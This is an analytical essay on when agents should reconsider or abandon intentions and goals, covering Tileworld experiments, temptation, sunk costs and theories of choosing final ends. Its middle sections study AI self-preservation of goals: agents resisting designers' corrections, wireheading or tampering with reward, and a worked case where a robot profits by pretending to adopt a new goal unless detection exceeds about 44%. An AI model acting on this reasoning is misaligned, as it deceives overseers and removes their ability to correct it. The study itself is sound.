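| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacing it as planned | No |
| A spare tube of a worse kind is at hand | No | Using the tube it brought | Yes |
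| A slightly better spare is at hand, and comparing the two is easy | No | Using the spare, for a gain worth the effort | No |
| A slightly better spare is at hand, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | Using the spare, for a gain not worth the delay | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube but would have chosen the other if it had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because thinking about it and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

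No override can get every case right. If it fired exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only trade wasted deliberation against missed opportunities. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If the tubes hardly differ, it should stick with the one it brought. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

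### How often to check

An override can react only to news that reaches the agent, so the agent also needs to decide how often to look. A small model shows what this depends on. (It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.)

Suppose an agent works towards a goal in steps. At each step, there is a small probability *p* that the goal becomes pointless without the agent noticing. Every step after that wastes *w* units of resources. A check uses *c* units and always reveals whether the goal still has a point.

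If the agent checks every *n* steps, checking costs *c*/*n* per step. When the goal becomes pointless, this happens on average about halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes about *n*/2 steps before it finds out. The expected waste is therefore about *pwn*/2 per step, and the total is

cost per step ≈ *c*/*n* + *pwn*/2

Checking less often makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when its derivative, −*c*/*n*² + *pw*/2, equals zero, which gives

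*n* = √(2*c*/*pw*)

Suppose a check sets the agent back as much as one wasted step, so *c* = *w* = 1, and *p* = 0.005, so a goal lasts about 200 steps on average. The best *n* is then √400 = 20.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of wasted steps | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2000 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0250 | 0.1250 |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| 40 | 0.0250 | 0.1000 | 0.1250 |
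| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.2000 | 0.2125 |

Checking twice or half as often as the best rate adds only 25% to the total effort spent on checking and on pursuing pointless goals, so an agent with a rough idea of *p* will do nearly as well as one that knows it exactly. The best rate is proportional to the square root of *p*, so an agent whose goals become pointless four times as often should check only twice as often.

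Making checks easier also helps. If *c* falls to 0.25, the best interval is 10 steps and the total loss halves to 0.05. The traveller might make checking easier by joining the organisers' mailing list instead of searching their website.

In the model, *p* and *w* are the same at every step, but in practice they often vary. If the traveller knows the organisers will decide on Friday whether to go ahead, she should check on Friday and hardly at all before then. If her next step is to buy a non-refundable ticket, she should check just before buying it, however recently she last looked.

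### Experiments in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) presented a simulated world in which researchers could vary both the agent's policy and how fast its surroundings changed. As Cariani describes it, the agent moves one square at a time on a grid with obstacles. Holes of one or more squares appear and disappear, and the agent earns each hole's points by pushing a tile into every one of its squares. Pollack and Ringuette intended this as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

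Their agent follows the 1988 design. When it deliberates, it either chooses the hole with the highest score or uses a more careful estimate:

likely value = score ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)

A hole's likely value is roughly its points per step, with the distance from the hole to each tile counted twice because the agent has to fetch the tile and bring it back. Suppose hole A is worth 12 points and is 4 steps away, and the two tiles it needs are 1 and 3 steps from it. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 8) = 1. Hole B is worth 20 points but is 10 steps away, and its two tiles are each 5 steps from it, so its likely value is 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or about 0.67.

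The override in this agent uses only the scores. A new hole reopens deliberation if its score exceeds the current target's by more than a threshold *v*. If B appears while the agent is heading for A, B's score is 8 points higher. With *v* = 10, the agent ignores B. With *v* = 5, it reconsiders, but if it uses likely value, it stays with A and the deliberation is wasted. The threshold can also be negative, and an agent with *v* = −∞ deliberates about every hole that appears.

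The first Tileworld was not a very good test of filtering because choosing a hole was too easy. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that an agent may not need a separate filter if deliberation is extremely simple.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a timetable. Their cautious agent reconsiders at every tick of the clock, and their bold agent only when it has finished its current plan. A third agent reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, since it wasted no time on second thoughts. The cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast. (Cariani would rather call the bold agent "stubborn", since boldness could equally well mean a readiness to change one's plans.)

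This is what we would expect from the checking model, because a higher *p* calls for more frequent checks. Longer planning time, which Kinny and Georgeff also tested, should have the opposite effect. An agent that takes longer to plan loses more each time it starts again, so the world has to change faster before caution is worthwhile.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer world that gave the agent much more to deliberate about. The agent could now carry several tiles, but the more it carried, the faster it burned fuel, and it had to refuel at a station. Tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could also stockpile tiles in particular places.

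The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. The least committed agent stopped to think about every change it noticed, and the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan. Each of the 154 combinations had 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks. The table compares the scores of the most and the least committed agents. The *t* statistic measures the difference between their average scores relative to the variation between trials.

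| Rate of change | *t* | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | *p* < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | *p* < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | *p* < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | *p* < 0.0005 |
| 30 | 4.91 | *p* < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | *p* < 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | *p* < 0.02 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | *p* < 0.25 |

Commitment helped at every rate of change, though not significantly at the two extremes. Its benefit rose with the rate of change and then fell. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear, and the agent has time to think about all of them, so a filter saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has less time to think, so the filter becomes more useful. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more. Beyond a certain point, an agent didn't benefit from more commitment or suffer from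 less.

These results agree only in part with Kinny and Georgeff's, though Pollack presents them as confirmation. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did best in the fastest-changing worlds, but Pollack's least committed agent never came out ahead. A likely reason is that Pollack's committed agent had an override, so it could still react to something important, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent had to finish its plan whatever happened. Deliberation was also harder in Pollack's richer world, which puts an agent that deliberates constantly at a disadvantage. If this explanation is right, a fast-changing world is a reason to give an agent a good override, but not necessarily to make it cautious about everything.

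### Deciding at run time

A designer who fixes the timetable or threshold in advance has to guess how fast the agent's world will change. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons instead let the agent decide, while it is running, whether to deliberate. They build on Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's idea that deliberation is one of the actions an agent can choose. The agent deliberates if it estimates that doing so is worth more than continuing its current plan.

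Cariani sets out one of their two methods for Tileworld. The agent compares the distance to its intended hole with the following estimate:

average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

This estimate is a rough guess at the distance to the nearest new hole. If it is greater than the distance to the intended hole, the agent keeps going. Otherwise, it deliberates. Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12. With one new hole, the estimate is 12, so the agent keeps going. With three, it is 4, so the agent deliberates. An agent near the edge of the grid has a higher average distance, so it is more likely to keep its plan.

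The test takes almost no computation, and it adapts to the rate of change because new holes accumulate sooner when the world changes faster. In Schut and Wooldridge's simulations, an agent with run-time control outperformed agents with fixed policies. The second method treats the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions by an agent that can't see the whole state of its world. This method is more principled, but it requires the designer to specify how likely each change is and what the agent will observe.

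Cariani objects that the simple test leaves out most of what matters, including how many points a hole is worth and where the new holes are. It also doesn't cover any task other than filling holes. He doubts, too, that it should be called reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only compares two readings of its surroundings. The limited scope is the main problem. The objection to the name is mostly about the label, and a quick test would be just as useful under a more modest one.

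Cariani wants an override that works for any task. An agent has to deliberate to know how desirable an option is overall, so Cariani instead uses the separate factors that make an option desirable, and only those the agent already knows with little or no effort. The override triggers reconsideration when a new option beats the current intention on at least one of these factors by the margin set for that factor.

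For the traveller, the factors that are easy to check might be the fee, the date and the length of the flight. An invitation that pays $2,000 more than New York would make her reconsider, and so would one that saves her ten hours of travel. She doesn't first have to work out how either would affect her career. Pollack and Ringuette's override is the special case in which the score is the only factor. Cariani also shows why the score may not be enough. An agent that needs only two more points to reach its target should notice a two-point hole beside it, even if it is on its way to a distant hole worth five.

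The rule has two weaknesses. An option that is slightly better on every factor never triggers it, even though the small gains could add up to a large one. An agent that tracks many factors will also often reconsider options that are excellent in one respect and hopeless in the others. Cariani calls for simulations to compare his proposal with the alternatives. Until someone runs them, the run-time tests are better supported, though only in Tileworld.

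### Resolutions and temptation

All these policies rest on the assumption that reconsideration takes time but gives the right answer. People also have reason to avoid reconsidering when their judgment is likely to be bad. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) examines the philosopher Richard Holton's account of this in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*.

Holton argues that temptation often works by changing a person's judgment. When a smoker who has decided to quit lights a cigarette, she has usually come to think that this one would be all right. This happens partly because she expects to give in, and finds it uncomfortable to believe both that she will smoke and that she ought not to. Changing her mind removes the discomfort, but her judgment can then no longer help her resist.

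On Holton's account, a resolution can help her. It consists of two intentions, one not to smoke and another not to reconsider the first. If she doesn't reconsider, her judgment has no opportunity to shift.

Suppose that in the checking model, each time an agent reconsiders, there is a 10% chance that temptation makes it drop a goal that is still worth 30. This adds an expected loss of 3 to each check, so *c* rises from 1 to 4 and the best interval between checks doubles from 20 steps to 40. The agent should still check, but less often, and preferably when it isn't tempted.

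Critics of Holton ask why the second intention should be stronger than the first. Sarah Paul argues that a tempting drink already raises the question of whether to have it, and that once the question has come up, the answer is obvious. John Maier points out that any reason to give up the first intention seems to be a reason to give up the second as well.

Liberman develops this worry into an argument that temptation affects an intention not to reconsider as strongly as it affects the original intention. Temptation makes it seem to the agent that there is a reason to do the tempting thing. If a rational agent sees a reason to pursue an end and there is only one rational way to achieve it, she will see an equally strong reason to take that means. Suppose someone has resolved to go to the gym at seven and intends not to reconsider. When the alarm rings, she seems to have a strong reason to stay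 in bed. She can't rationally stay in bed while still intending to go, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to give up that intention. She can't rationally give it up without reconsidering it, so she also seems to have an equally strong reason to abandon her intention not to reconsider.

Holton's answer is willpower, which he regards as at least a skill, and which people can strengthen with practice or exhaust by overuse. This explains how someone might withstand the pressure, but not why she needs two intentions to do it. A better defence may be that the second intention gives her an easier task. She can have the thought of staying in bed without starting to weigh it up, and refusing to start can be easier than weighing it up and still deciding to get up.

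Liberman also cites a reply from Brian Hedden that doesn't depend on willpower. If a person has evidence that she usually forms sensible intentions, and that her urge to reconsider often comes from temptation, it is rational for her not to reconsider unless she has strong evidence that this time is different. The reply is close to Bratman's defence of good habits. Its weakness is that a tempted person may easily persuade herself that this time is different, so she needs to decide beforehand what would count as strong evidence (perhaps an injured knee, but not sleepiness).

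Liberman's own proposal replaces the second intention with a desire to keep to the first. A rational agent can have conflicting desires, so the reason for staying in bed puts no pressure on her to give up her desire to be someone who goes. This seems to avoid the argument, but a desire does less than an intention to settle what she will do. Someone can sincerely want to keep her resolution, recognise that she wants to, and still stay in bed.

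### Can forming an intention create a reason?

If an agent should sometimes keep an intention that it would have dropped on reflection, the intention itself may seem to be a reason to act. Philosophers call this bootstrapping and usually consider it absurd. Suppose the traveller decides on a whim to walk forty kilometres to the airport when she could take the train. If intending to walk gave her a reason to walk, adopting this foolish plan would make it less foolish.

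Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, finds a version of this idea in Davidson. He reads Davidson as saying that someone who intends to do something "for no reason" has no reason *besides* the intention. Alonso rejects this view and holds that such a person literally has no reason.

Alonso gives the example of someone doodling idly in a coffee shop. She will stop to talk to a pleasant neighbour who comes in, or for almost any other reason. But if the neighbour is unpleasant, she may keep doodling so that he won't notice her. If her husband then suggests leaving, she will probably ask him to wait, although she would have left at once if she had been doodling for no reason. Her intention to doodle is the same in both cases, but it is more stable when she has a reason for it. Alonso concludes that an ordinary commitment consists of an intention together with the agent's endorsement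 of reasons for it, and that an intention alone is less stable than philosophers usually assume.

Alonso's account avoids bootstrapping, because the extra stability comes from the reasons. But it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the traveller has to choose between two equally good hotels and picks one at random. She has reasons to stay in a hotel but none to prefer this one, yet it would be silly to keep reconsidering the choice.

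Bratman's view explains this without counting the intention as a reason. A good habit of not reopening settled questions justifies *not thinking* about the other hotel, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer the one she chose. The habit doesn't justify the walk to the airport in the same way. She can be reasonable in not reconsidering a plan that was unreasonable to begin with, but a habit of not reconsidering even forty-kilometre walks would have poor results.

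An intention can also create reasons indirectly, through what the agent does because of it. If the traveller tells a colleague which hotel she has chosen and he books a room there, she has a real reason not to switch, because he is relying on her. That reason would disappear if he changed his booking. This is not absurd, because a foolish plan still gains no support if nobody relies on it.

### Sunk costs

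An agent that sticks to its goals may seem to commit the sunk-cost fallacy. A sunk cost is one that the agent has already incurred and can't recover. Nothing the agent does now can change it, so it should not affect the decision. For example, someone who sits through a dull film because she has paid for the ticket wastes her evening and still doesn't get her money back.

Agents that seem to keep a goal because of sunk costs are often responding to future costs. Suppose the traveller values attending the New York workshop at $900 and speaking in Chicago at $1,200, and a ticket to either city costs $500.

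| Situation | Value of New York from now on | Value of Chicago from now on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has bought no ticket | 900 − 500 = $400 | 1,200 − 500 = $700 | Chicago |
| She has a New York ticket and can't return it | $900 | 1,200 − 500 = $700 | New York |
| She has a New York ticket and can return it for $400 | $900 | 1,200 − 500 + 400 = $1,100 | Chicago |
| She can't return it, and the organisers cancel the workshop | $0 | 1,200 − 500 = $700 | Chicago |

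In the second row, buying the ticket has changed the best choice from Chicago to New York, because New York would now cost her nothing more, while Chicago would cost another $500. The calculation doesn't include the $500 she has already spent. If she flew to New York in the last row because she had already paid, she would be committing the sunk cost fallacy.

Similarly, a goal the agent has already planned for needs less further planning than a new one, so a new goal has to be better by enough to justify the effort of working out how to achieve it. In Tileworld, the committed agents did well without counting their past effort. An override threshold is consistent with this if it reflects the effort of deliberating and switching. If the threshold rose with past effort, the agent would commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

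Past effort can also be evidence of how much work remains. If the traveller has worked for three months on a talk that she expected to finish in one, the rest will probably also take longer than she planned, which usually counts in favour of stopping. Someone who commits the sunk cost fallacy treats the same three months as a reason to continue.

One way to tell reasonable persistence from the sunk cost fallacy is to imagine that a colleague takes over the traveller's ticket, her half-finished slides and her promises to other people, but has invested nothing himself. If he would also go to New York, her persistence is reasonable. If he would choose Chicago, and she is sticking with New York only because of what she has already invested, she should go to Chicago too.

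## Giving up a final goal

When the traveller compares New York with Chicago, she can ask which trip does more for her career. She can't compare final goals this way, because she holds them for their own sake. She can drop a relativised goal when she stops believing in the reason for it, but a final goal doesn't depend on a further reason. And if she adopts new goals only when they serve ones she already has, as goal autonomy requires, her final goals seem fixed for life unless she achieves them or finds them impossible.

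### Why an agent would protect its final goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all systems that come close to rational economic behaviour will protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) reasons more generally that an agent is more likely to work for its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

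We can write this as an inequality. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes by its present final goals, and let *V* be the function it would have after a change. The agent should keep *U* if

E[*U* | it keeps *U*] > E[*U* | it switches to *V*]

where E stands for the expected score. *U* does the scoring on both sides, because the agent still has its present goals when it decides. *V* matters only through what the agent would do after the switch.

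An agent with the final goal *U* can usually expect a higher score on *U* if it keeps that goal than if it replaces it with another goal, *V*. If it keeps *U*, it will continue to choose the actions it expects to score highest on *U*. An equally capable successor with the goal *V*, in the same situation, can match that score only if pursuing *V* happens to lead it to actions that are equally good for *U*.

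*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives (2013)* gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function, *U*, counts only games of chess. Someone wants to replace *U* with *V*, which also counts games of checkers, so that the robot will play both. Suppose the robot now plays 10 games of chess a day, and after the change would play 5 games of chess and 7 of checkers. The change would raise its daily score from 10 to 12 under *V* but lower it from 10 to 5 under *U*. The robot resists because it uses *U* to decide whether to accept the change.

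Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since any intelligent agent will change its subgoals as it learns more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches the weaker conclusion that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random. The inequality also assumes that promoting a goal means raising its expected score. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need some account of what it means to promote a goal, and expresses doubt that existing accounts can support his more alarming conclusions.

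### Which agents would change their own utility function

An agent might not use its present goals to judge a future in which it no longer has them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out what follows if it doesn't. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three types of agent:

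- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if a modification would make no difference to them.
- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees how a modification would change what it does.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays seriously and 0.1 when it doesn't care about the game, and that each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. A constant score of *s* per step then adds up to *s* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*s*.

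| Agent | Expected total if it leaves its utility function alone | Expected total if it enters the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Leaves its utility function alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives the maximum is an optimal policy. After the switch, the agent has no incentive to play chess, and in the worst case its only incentive is to survive so that it keeps receiving the maximum score. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only modifications that serve its original utility function equally well, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

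*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had argued that an agent would not modify its utility function, but assumed that the agent would do so only if the change brought a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their result also covers an agent that breaks ties at random. The result doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. A realistic agent keeps its goal of maximising reward, but it might still tamper with the chess program to get the reward for winning when it has lost.

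A realistic agent's stability is also a drawback if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, because it will resist their corrections. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

### When a change of goal pays

The proof assumes that the agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and not on its self-modifications. This leaves out anyone who can see the agent's goals and treats the agent differently because of them. If such people exist, the right side of the inequality can be larger.

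*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests, for example, that a system short of money might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. Suppose the chess robot has enough money left to power 100 more games. A drinks company offers to pay for the power for another 900 if the robot really adopts promoting the company's drinks as a second final goal. The robot expects that it would then spend 40% of its total power on advertising and the rest on chess.

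| Option | Expected games of chess |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 |
| Really adopt the new goal | 600 |
| Pretend to adopt it, with probability *d* that the company finds out and pays nothing | 1,000(1 − *d*) + 100*d* = 1,000 − 900*d* |

Really changing is better than refusing, even though the robot cares only about chess when it decides. Pretending to change is better still if the company can't tell the difference. If *d* is the chance of detection, pretending and really changing are equally good when 1,000 − 900*d* = 600, so the robot should really change only if *d* is above 4/9, or about 44%. The new goal also has to be a final one, because if the robot held it only relative to getting the money, it could drop the goal as soon as the company had paid.

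Bostrom describes a similar case in which potential partners won't make a deal with an agent because they can't trust it to do its part. The agent might then adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let the partners verify the change. Threats can have the same effect as payments. For example, a defeated military system may accept changes that preserve some of its goals if it would otherwise be destroyed.

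Two of Bostrom's exceptions can arise without another party. First, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as to be motivated by compassion. Changing its goals to fit then has higher expected utility under *U*. Second, storing part of a utility function may use resources that would achieve more elsewhere. If a clause about damaged chessboards has a one in 1,000 chance of mattering, and would then save 50 games, keeping it saves an expected 0.05 games. If storing it uses the power needed to play one game, the robot should delete it.

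In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals. For example, the robot that sells itself to the drinks company has not learned anything bad about chess.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The argument relies on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

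In a version of one of their examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on Monday, doesn't press the button, and does no painting on Tuesday. On their view, she wasn't instrumentally irrational on either day, because she was working towards her goal on Monday and no longer had it on Tuesday.

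In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan denies only that abandoning a goal is instrumentally irrational, and makes no prediction about what agents will do.

One critic replies that Marian goes wrong on Monday, when she decides not to press the button even though she still has the goal and knows that pressing the button is necessary to achieve it. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that the means in question is the goal itself, and that while an agent still has a goal, it can't have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever fails. This seems right, since a traveller who wants to be in New York and deliberately arranges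 no transport is irrational even if a friend then happens to offer her a lift.

The reply works less well against an agent that drops its goal the moment it decides to. On what philosophers call the wide-scope view, instrumental rationality forbids having an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending that means. An agent can avoid this combination by intending the means or by giving up the end. Someone who simply stops wanting the wall to be blue therefore never has the forbidden combination, whereas Marian has it for the rest of Monday.

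Other commenters object that the paper describes a short-sighted agent. An agent that counts only the paperclips it makes at this step has no reason to avoid an action that also turns it into a cake maker, but an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make does have a reason. Southan answers that an agent could look ahead, use its present goal, and still treat a later failure as irrelevant because it will no longer have the goal by then.

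This answer seems to change what the goal is. If an agent doesn't mind an unfinished wall once it has stopped caring, its goal is that the wall be blue *as long as it wants this*. Such an agent has no instrumental reason to protect its goal, and means-rationality permits such an agent. But Marian's goal, as described, was simply that the wall be blue, and she can see on Monday that letting the goal lapse will leave the wall half white.

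It also isn't obvious that irrationality must happen at a particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who puts off her book every day may be an example, since no single day's delay ruins it. If Tenenbaum is right, showing that Marian wasn't irrational on Monday or on Tuesday doesn't quite show that she wasn't irrational over the two days together. Unlike the writer, however, Marian doesn't keep her goal throughout.

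Another commenter argues that designers will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values anyway, partly because people roughly do the same. Southan finds this plausible. But the argument covers only the agents people are likely to build, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any rational agent.

### Choosing something to live for

Southan and colleagues set aside ends-rationality because the argument they criticise is about means. Many philosophers think an agent can also have reasons for or against its final ends. For example, Raz (2005) assumes in *Instrumental Rationality* that an agent's reasons come from facts about the value of actions. On that assumption, someone who discovers that her life's aim is worthless has a reason to drop it, whatever her other goals are. But it is hard to explain how an agent could reason its way to a new final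 end.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, tries to explain how someone can rationally choose a final goal using only ordinary reasoning about means. His character Kate is a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end.

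Schmidtz argues that being a surgeon need not be only a means to Kate's goal of having a career, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. For example, he may have cultivated a love of writing to help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be one when she stopped caring about prestige. But her goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and her commitment to surgery remains.

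Dignum and Conte's rule for forming goals can represent this if *q* is "Kate has settled on a career" and *p* is "Kate has the final goal of being a surgeon". The rule then gives her the candidate goal of *acquiring* a goal. The condition after the bar applies to that candidate goal, which lapses once she has settled on a career. The rule attaches no condition to the goal of being a surgeon, so an agent can acquire a final goal for the sake of an old one and the new goal need not depend on the old one afterwards. The chess robot resists checkers because it has no comparable goal of finding more things to care about.

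Schmidtz treats choosing a career or a spouse as part of a broader end of finding things to live for. That end seems to need a justification too. In his most ambitious model, he justifies it by its contribution to survival, since people with something to live for are more likely to survive. People at first seek survival only by instinct, but it becomes a means to the ends they have acquired. Schmidtz accepts that this justification is circular. He thinks the circle is harmless because each link is a factual claim about what helps with what, and because an agent can leave its original instinct behind.

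The philosopher Bernard Williams held, by contrast, that some reason must be accepted without a further reason to support it. One can also ask whether a whole circle of mutually supporting ends is worth having, though Schmidtz thinks that once every link is justified, nothing is left to justify. He concedes that the argument does not apply to someone who doesn't want to live and has no other desire that could serve the same purpose.

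A more practical problem is that wanting something to live for hardly narrows the choice of what to live for. Collecting bottle tops might satisfy that wish as well as practicing surgery does. Schmidtz answers that people also have ends they never chose, such as surviving and being good at what they do, and can judge a possible new end against these.

The account explains why an agent would adopt a final goal better than it explains why an agent would drop one. If an injury ends Kate's career as a surgeon, her old goal of settling on something becomes active again and gives her reason to look for a replacement. But while surgery still absorbs her, that goal gives her no reason to give surgery up.

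### Making final ends fit together

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) deals more directly with revising final ends. Richardson thinks people can deliberate about these ends by making them more specific and by adjusting them until they fit together and support one another. He thinks they can do this without a supreme end that all the others serve or a common scale on which to weigh them.

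Suppose the traveller has two final ends, being a devoted parent and contributing to her field. She takes the first to mean never missing a birthday and the second to mean accepting every invitation to speak, so they conflict whenever a workshop falls on a birthday. She could rank them and sacrifice one each time. On Richardson's approach, she can also ask what being a devoted parent involves. She may conclude that it means being someone her children can rely on, which requires keeping her promises but not attending every birthday. If some other end, such as being admired by everyone she meets, keeps conflicting with the rest however she specifies it, she has a reason to drop it.

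In the preservation argument, the agent has a complete utility function, which already settles how much one end is worth in terms of another. The traveller's ends are too vague for that, so she also has to work out what *U* is. Bostrom similarly suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

An instrumentalist could answer that the traveller has only found a better way to satisfy ends she already had. That is plausible for the birthdays, but less so for dropping the wish for admiration, since she doesn't get admiration in any form. The more serious objection is that coherence permits too much. She could also make her ends fit together by caring less about her children, and a miser's ends may fit together perfectly. Richardson needs some ends or judgments to count regardless of how well they fit with the others, and people disagree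 about which ones.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone who enrols in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull and have to promise herself chocolate for sitting through one. She takes the class because she wants to hear what music lovers hear, not for the chocolate, though she can't yet say clearly what they hear.

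Callard calls the music student's reason for taking the class *proleptic*, or anticipatory. Part of it is something that moves her now, such as the chocolate or the wish to please a teacher, and part is the value of music, which she grasps only dimly. She acts on this reason while recognising that it falls short of the one she hopes to have later. Kate had a goal she understood and that was enough to justify her choice, but the music student's present goals can't fully justify hers, so Callard's account departs further from the instrumental picture than Schmidtz's does.

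One could reply that the student's goal of becoming a music lover already justifies the class, so Bostrom's exception for preferences about one's own goals would cover her. Callard answers that this wish depends on the value it aims at. The student wants to love music because she has begun to see value in it, and she will understand her wish properly only if she succeeds. It remains open to dispute whether this makes proleptic reasons a separate kind of reason or whether they are ordinary desires with a vague object.

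Aspiration can also be hard to tell from corruption. A recruit to a cult may also feel that the members understand something she can't yet appreciate, and if the training works, she will be glad she joined. Her later approval proves little, since the chess robot would also approve of checkers once someone had changed it. Callard can say that music is worth loving and the cult is not, but the learner can't yet judge this. The process Callard describes is gradual, though, which gives the learner some protection. After a term of classes, the student can ask whether she hears more in a symphony than she did at the start, and whether people she already trusts recognise what she is coming to care about. The robot that takes the drinks company's money changes all at once, so it has no chance to stop halfway.

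## How people and language-model agents keep and abandon goals

A rule for dropping goals can be sensible even if nobody follows it. Psychologists have studied when people keep or drop a goal. Computer scientists now test language-model agents in similar ways. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools.

### How choosing a goal changes thinking

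According to the Rubicon model (Heckhausen and Gollwitzer, 1987), people think differently once they have chosen a goal. The model is named after the river Julius Caesar crossed, committing himself to civil war. *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action* (Achtziger and Gollwitzer, 2018) divides the pursuit of a goal into deliberating, planning, acting and evaluating. The model predicts that people who are still deliberating will weigh the value and feasibility of each wish impartially. After choosing, they will think mainly about when, where and how to act, and become more optimistic about succeeding.

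In 1989, Gollwitzer and Kinney tested whether people are more optimistic about their control over an outcome once they have decided how to act. Participants tried to switch on a light by pressing or not pressing a button, but the light came on at random. When it came on in 75% of trials, participants who had already decided how to proceed overestimated their control, while those who were still choosing between two machines gave much lower estimates. When it came on in only 25% of trials, both groups gave modest estimates.

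This optimism could delay the dropping of goals, since an optimist will be slow to believe that a goal is impossible. But in experiments by Brandstätter and Frank, participants in a planning frame of mind persisted longer than deliberating participants with a difficult puzzle, and gave up sooner once a task seemed impossible or persisting became unpleasant. This is roughly single-minded commitment, except that participants also gave up because of unpleasantness.

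Gagné and Lydon asked people in romantic relationships to weigh the pros and cons of a decision. Participants rated their partners more highly if the decision concerned the relationship than if it didn't. In a further study, only highly committed participants showed this effect. They seem to have defended their choice when asked to think about it again, whereas policies on reconsideration mostly assume that an agent that reopens a question will answer it honestly.

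The evidence for the model has limits. Achtziger and Gollwitzer report that the effects usually fade with time, and that some appear only in certain people, such as those low in social anxiety. Researchers had not yet tested the frames of mind that the model assigns to acting and evaluating. Gollwitzer co-developed the model and co-wrote many of the studies supporting it.

### If-then plans and the cost of persisting

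People can strengthen a goal with an if-then plan, such as "if I come home in the evening, then I will go jogging". In *Nothing Will Stop Me?*, Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues (2017) tested whether such plans make people persist regardless of the consequences. Participants saw a coloured card and had to pick a card of the same colour as quickly as possible. Two of the four cards matched, and one of these appeared 150 milliseconds before the rest. Picking the early card best served the goal of being quick, but it carried a penalty.

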